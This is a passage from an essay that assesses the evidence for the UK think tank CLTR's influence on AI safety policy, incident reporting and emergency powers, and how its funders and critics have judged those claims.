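CLTR and its co-authors deserve some credit for seeing this need two years early, but that falls well short of showing that they caused the institute's creation. The taskforce's first budget was almost fifty times the combined yearly cost of the two proposals, and the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had made AI a priority for many governments. If CLTR and its co-authors helped, they probably did so by making the idea familiar to officials who later had the money and political backing to act on it, though no public evidence shows that this happened.

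CLTR has had some visible contact with the AI Safety Institute, which ran the secretariat for the international scientific report that CLTR commented on in 2024. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute used the proposals that CLTR says it gave. There seems to be no public record of a secondment from CLTR. By comparison, GovAI reports that its researchers worked with the institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Joint research is easier to check because it normally leads to papers with named authors.

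There is the least evidence of CLTR's influence on the risk teams inside DSIT, such as the Central AI Risk Function. In *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 CLTR paper, Shaffer Shane suggested that this team and the institute could use reports of AI incidents in their risk assessments. The team already existed by then, so his suggestion is no evidence that CLTR helped to create it. Lord Vallance's confirmation that DSIT "regularly engages" CLTR is also weak evidence, since he was answering a question about genetics.

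### Advice on a law that has not arrived

In spring 2024 CLTR wrote a brief for DSIT on how frontier AI developers should govern risk. CLTR wanted it to inform future regulation and to improve practice inside the companies. The second aim could have been met without a new law, but no company seems to have publicly credited the brief with a change in its practices.

CLTR's proposals on incident reporting were more specific. In aviation and medicine, authorities collect and investigate reports of incidents so that others can avoid the same failures. Shaffer Shane argued that the UK had no effective equivalent for AI, even though news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. Some regulators would collect some reports, but he thought they would probably miss new kinds of harm from frontier systems, and that DSIT might learn of these from the news.

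He recommended that the government first report incidents in its own use of AI in public services, perhaps by extending an existing transparency standard. DSIT would then ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps were, and finally build a team to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database. CLTR made a similar case to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which was looking at AI in government.

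In September 2025 CLTR published a report on AI emergencies. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary of the report, quotes CLTR's view that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". CLTR thought voluntary commitments from AI companies were too fragile to rely on. It wanted the UK's planned AI bill to make companies report serious incidents and to let ministers demand information from companies during a crisis, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. CLTR also asked for a national AI security strategy similar to the one for biological security.

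The bill that was supposed to contain all this has not appeared. Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the companies behind the most powerful models. Over a year later, when CLTR published its emergency proposals, ministers had not announced the bill's scope or a date for consultation. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. Reynolds argued that the country could lose access to the best models if it passed such a law, and that no country could pass one alone. Officials reportedly feared that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

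Ministers differ in what they say about AI regulation. On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Four days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). By October 2026 Narayan sat in cabinet, and the Cabinet Office published his speech jointly with a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. DSIT no longer seems to be in charge of AI policy, so the contacts CLTR built there may be less useful now, unless the same officials moved with the work.

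By its own account, CLTR advised the government on frontier AI regulation, but policy does not match its advice. It argued for regulation to a secretary of state in 2024, and a different one has now ruled it out. CLTR may still have affected how officials think about the problem, or what they wrote in drafts that nobody outside government has seen. That could reasonably be called informing policy, but it is not a change in policy. There is also no way to check it until a draft or consultation becomes public. The advice could still matter later, because a government that suddenly needs a law tends to use existing proposals.

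### Incident reporting by another route

Something like this may be happening with incident reporting. On 12 October 2026 the government said it would consider how operators could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which act with little human supervision.

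A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This appears to be the clause that Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

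The bill has moved slowly. It was at report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a major vote was due on 24 November. If the bill passes, secondary legislation will still decide much of what companies have to report.

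This is a fairly good match with CLTR's advice. The interest in near misses fits the aviation model that Shaffer Shane had recommended two years earlier. The government's plan is narrower in one respect, because it focuses on cyber security and essential services, while CLTR wanted to begin with the government's own use of AI and eventually collect reports from every UK regulator. CLTR was also one of many advocates, as Shaffer Shane himself wrote that "a broad consensus of experts", the US and Chinese governments and the EU all supported incident reporting. Events probably explain the timing better than any paper does. In his speech, Narayan referred to the "extraordinary predictions" that AI companies and their employees had made in recent weeks.

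Others have called for emergency powers more visibly than CLTR. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the same bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk". According to TechRound, eleven MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported it. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that a group of peers also called for emergency powers in September, including an AI "kill switch". CLTR had published its own proposal eight months before Sobel's amendment and may have helped to make the idea respectable. However, the amendment and the peers' call were proposals from parliamentarians, not government policy. If ministers take such powers, ControlAI will find it easier than CLTR to document its part, because it campaigned in public for a particular amendment.

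## How do funders and outside observers judge the claims?

In August 2023, Founders Pledge published a profile recommending CLTR to donors, according to the EA Forum entry on CLTR. It had two main reasons. It thought UK policy mattered well beyond the UK, because leading AI companies had offices in London and other governments might copy the UK. It also thought CLTR had "a proven track record" of influencing that policy. The first reason doesn't depend on CLTR's past influence, so a donor could doubt the track record and still reasonably give.

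Founders Pledge credits CLTR with contributing to policy changes in defence AI, biosecurity and risk assessment, and states no reservations about these claims. Its profile of CLTR does not mention interviews with officials, discuss other possible causes such as Covid-19, or estimate how different policy would have been without CLTR. It names two changes in risk assessment without describing CLTR's role in them.

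There is some evidence for the defence and biosecurity claims, but it comes from CLTR. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the Founders Pledge profile, which preserves the original links, the claim that the Ministry of Defence adopted many of CLTR's recommendations links to CLTR's own post about the defence strategy. The biosecurity claim links to CLTR's response to the biosecurity strategy. Other links go to the two strategies and the Cabinet Office's call for evidence, so readers can check what the government published but not why.

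Founders Pledge also makes a stronger claim than CLTR does in its two posts. In those posts, CLTR spoke for three organisations and said only that the biosecurity strategy matched their recommendations. Founders Pledge credits CLTR alone and makes a causal claim, writing that CLTR's help with the strategy was "leading to" the inclusion of its recommendations.

So the profile does not independently confirm what happened, but it does show that professional charity researchers found CLTR's account credible. They may have checked more than they published. Founders Pledge lists CLTR among the organisations it has "vetted and funded" in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. In a post about its research on advanced AI, it also calls CLTR one of four promising organisations it had "recently evaluated". Neither page explains what the vetting or evaluation involved.

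Longterm Wiki nevertheless describes Founders Pledge's profile as an "independent evaluation" that examines, among other things, CLTR's counterfactual impact. The profile contains no analysis of counterfactual impact, yet a claim that began with CLTR now looks like an outside finding.

### What other funders have published

The EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) gives a more useful, though very short, assessment. It reports on a round of grants that included $100,000 for CLTR. Michelle Hutchinson, one of the fund's managers, wrote that CLTR seemed to have connected well with researchers and policymakers and was starting to see concrete outputs. Her main concern was that research on the long-term future might not produce enough specific policy recommendations, "which would be a major block on CLTR's theory of change". She called the grant preliminary and planned to investigate further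 before the fund gave more.

*Future Proof* came out about two months later. Its nineteen recommendations partly addressed her concern, although several were vague. The EA Infrastructure Fund shows all such reports to grantees before publishing them, so CLTR had presumably seen the criticism and accepted it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave much more, over $2.8 million in three rounds by June 2022, by the EA Forum's count. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains how the first round worked. Six recommenders estimated how valuable additional money would be at each organisation. They and the two donors, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, then simulated what would happen if the donors delegated their money in different ways. The fund calls these scenarios "counterfactual", but they concern who decides on the grants, not what UK policy would have been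 without CLTR. The process also favours organisations that at least one recommender is excited about, so a grant does not mean that all six were impressed.

The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* records a further $769,000 for general support and describes CLTR's mission but not its results.

The largest of these grants came from Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, in August 2024 it recommended £4 million over three years and promised to match up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. The page categorizes the grant by focus area but does not assess CLTR's influence. The match covered new or increased donations, according to Longterm Wiki's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024). Some later donors may therefore have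 given more because of the match than because they had reassessed CLTR's work.

One member of Open Philanthropy's staff, Will Henshall, did give reasons. In a list of suggestions for individual donors (Open Philanthropy, 2024), he briefly recommended CLTR for its record of "rigorously developing policy ideas and thoughtfully sharing them with policymakers". He praised these activities but did not name a policy that changed as a result. Some of his colleagues did so for other groups in the same list. One credited Waitlist Zero with successful advocacy for a New York law on living organ donors, and another credited the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention with helping to get two pesticides de-registered in Nepal. Open Philanthropy called all these explanations "very brief and informal", so the difference should not be given much weight, though Henshall did have an obvious chance to mention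 a policy success.

A grant is mostly a bet on future work. A funder might reasonably pay £4 million for a one in ten chance of a major reform, knowing that the reform would probably not happen. Funders also consider how good the staff are and whether anyone else would pay. The grants are still some evidence about past work, because a large funder can ask for private documents or talk to officials in confidence. Three rounds of support from one fund suggest that its recommenders found nothing alarming. But these funders have not published any evidence from such checks, so the public has to take their judgement on trust.

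### How separate are these judgements?

CLTR's funders and evaluators are closely connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge* records $5.2 million in grants to Founders Pledge in 2018, and Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* records $500,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund. The December 2024 list that recommended CLTR also recommended Founders Pledge.

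Founders Pledge is one of CLTR's funders. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* names CLTR as a past recipient of the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Founders Pledge runs. The August 2024 grant was $2,600, too little to sway anyone's judgement. Founders Pledge was also the receiving charity when Tallinn later supported CLTR with about $1.08 million.

Some people also have ties to several of the organisations involved. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists a committee that includes Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy and Luke Ding, who sits on the Founders Pledge board and advises the EA Infrastructure Fund. Daniel was on the EA Infrastructure Fund's committee when the fund made its 2021 grant to CLTR. He had earlier worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as had some of CLTR's closest collaborators.

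None of this suggests anything improper. The field is small, and the EA Infrastructure Fund discloses conflicts. In the same 2021 report, it noted that Daniel had recused himself from a grant to an Oxford doctoral student. But these funders probably rely on much of the same information, so if CLTR overstated a success, several of them could repeat the error in good faith.

### A critic with no grant to defend

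Ministers and officials have no such ties, but those on record mostly confirm contact with CLTR without assessing its advice. Lord Vallance's answer about DNA screening is the clearest example. Founders Pledge, the EA Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy do not cite an independent evaluation in their published reasons for supporting CLTR either. This leaves donors with little evidence, but it should not count against CLTR, because a small think tank can do good work for years without anyone commissioning a study of it.

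In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, the donor Michael Dickens (2024) reviewed 28 organisations, most of them working on AI policy, and put CLTR among the five he would not fund. He skimmed a few of its reports, discussed two, and concluded with 75% confidence that they were "not good".

The report Dickens preferred was about risk governance at AI companies, the subject of CLTR's brief for DSIT that spring. He agreed that the companies' processes were inadequate and thought CLTR's changes would help a little, but he thought standard risk management was far too weak for a risk of human extinction. CLTR wanted specialist risk advisers to challenge a company's plans without making the final decision, whereas Dickens wanted them to have a veto. He also objected that the report seemed to rely on companies complying voluntarily, and that recommendations such as building consensus didn't give anyone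 a definite next step.

Dickens was harsher about CLTR's response to the government's 2022 plans for regulating AI. CLTR had asked for regulators with enough expertise and for rules that could adapt to new capabilities. Dickens pointed out that nobody would argue for the opposite, and called the response "mostly vacuous", although he found some firmer proposals in the full text. He suspected that CLTR might be trying to build influence by writing reports nobody could disagree with, and doubted that this would work.

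His review covered only AI. He spent one or two hours on each organisation and said he was not qualified to evaluate AI policy groups. He also favours public campaigns to pause AI development and, as a rule of thumb, avoids anything Open Philanthropy has funded, so a think tank that works quietly with officials was unlikely to do well. But his complaint about vague recommendations doesn't depend on his politics, and Hutchinson had a similar worry in 2021. CLTR has since become more specific. Its 2025 proposals on AI emergencies named particular legal powers and rejected reliance on voluntary commitments, which brought it nearer to the reviewer's position.

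The main disagreement is about work that outsiders cannot see. One commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* agreed that CLTR's AI publications were not very impressive, but thought most of CLTR's value came from private policy work. Another said Dickens should have sent his notes to the organisations for fact-checking, because many of them cannot discuss their work in public. Dickens had considered this and decided against it, partly because of the time it would take. No reply in the discussion is identifiably from CLTR.

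Dickens went too far in arguing that donors have no reason to trust an organisation's private advice if its public reports are poor. Advice for a particular official can be much more precise than a report meant for everyone, and the private comments on the defence strategy may have been. But the commenter's defence also creates a problem for CLTR, because small donors cannot check private work and have to rely on large funders who say they can.

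### A parliamentary group that reviewed its own impact

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group of MPs and peers set up in 2017, has reported on itself quite differently. Around the end of 2025, Sam Hilton, who helped run its secretariat from 2019, reviewed what had become of the successes he had claimed about five years earlier. He listed the "Key impact" for January 2024 to October 2025 as "None".

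That entry is less remarkable than it looks, because the group had no secretariat in those months. The colleague who ran it had had a family emergency, and the group lost its registration in March 2024. His other admissions were probably harder for him to make. He found that the UK had made "incremental, although not transformative, changes" to how it handles extreme risks. He had once counted a Future Generations Commissioner for Scotland as an impact because the government planned to create one, but he now thought that somewhat unlikely. He also acknowledged that a long inquiry into policymaking, with many interviews, had never been published.

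Hilton gives each policy change an impact rating and two percentages, one for attribution and one for the counterfactual. Attribution is usually the share of the credit that belongs to the group, and the counterfactual score is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. These can differ a lot. A group that did a third of the work on a reform might deserve a third of the credit, but its counterfactual score could be close to zero if its allies would have completed the reform anyway. The percentages are Hilton's guesses about his own work, in a document written partly for funders, but a reader can dispute a number more easily than a word like "contributed".

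Hilton thinks impact reporting in policy work is generally "very poorly done", even among groups linked to effective altruism, and wants funders to demand better. He objects to organisations that count meetings or press mentions as impact. He does not name CLTR, and his criticism only partly applies to it, because CLTR presents its lists of briefings and commentaries as work done rather than as impact. His method would suit *Future Proof* well because its recommendations are public and more than five years old.

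The group's claims also overlap with CLTR's. Hilton counts two early steps among his group's impacts: the creation of a House of Lords committee on risk management, and the government's promise in March 2021 to "review our approach to risk assessment". Founders Pledge credits CLTR with a later step, the longer time horizon that officials adopted in 2022. CLTR had also given evidence to the Lords committee. Both groups could have helped at different stages, but a donor who added their claims together would count much of the same reform twice.

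Hilton worked with both CLTR and the parliamentary group. *Future Proof* and CSER's *Angus Mercer*, a profile of CLTR's chief executive, both list him as one of the report's authors, and he was still working for the group one day a week when the report came out. His work on risk assessment could therefore count towards either organisation's record. He also found that others had followed up on the group's early successes after its own work slowed. CLTR was plausibly one of them, in which case it helped continue a reform that others had started.
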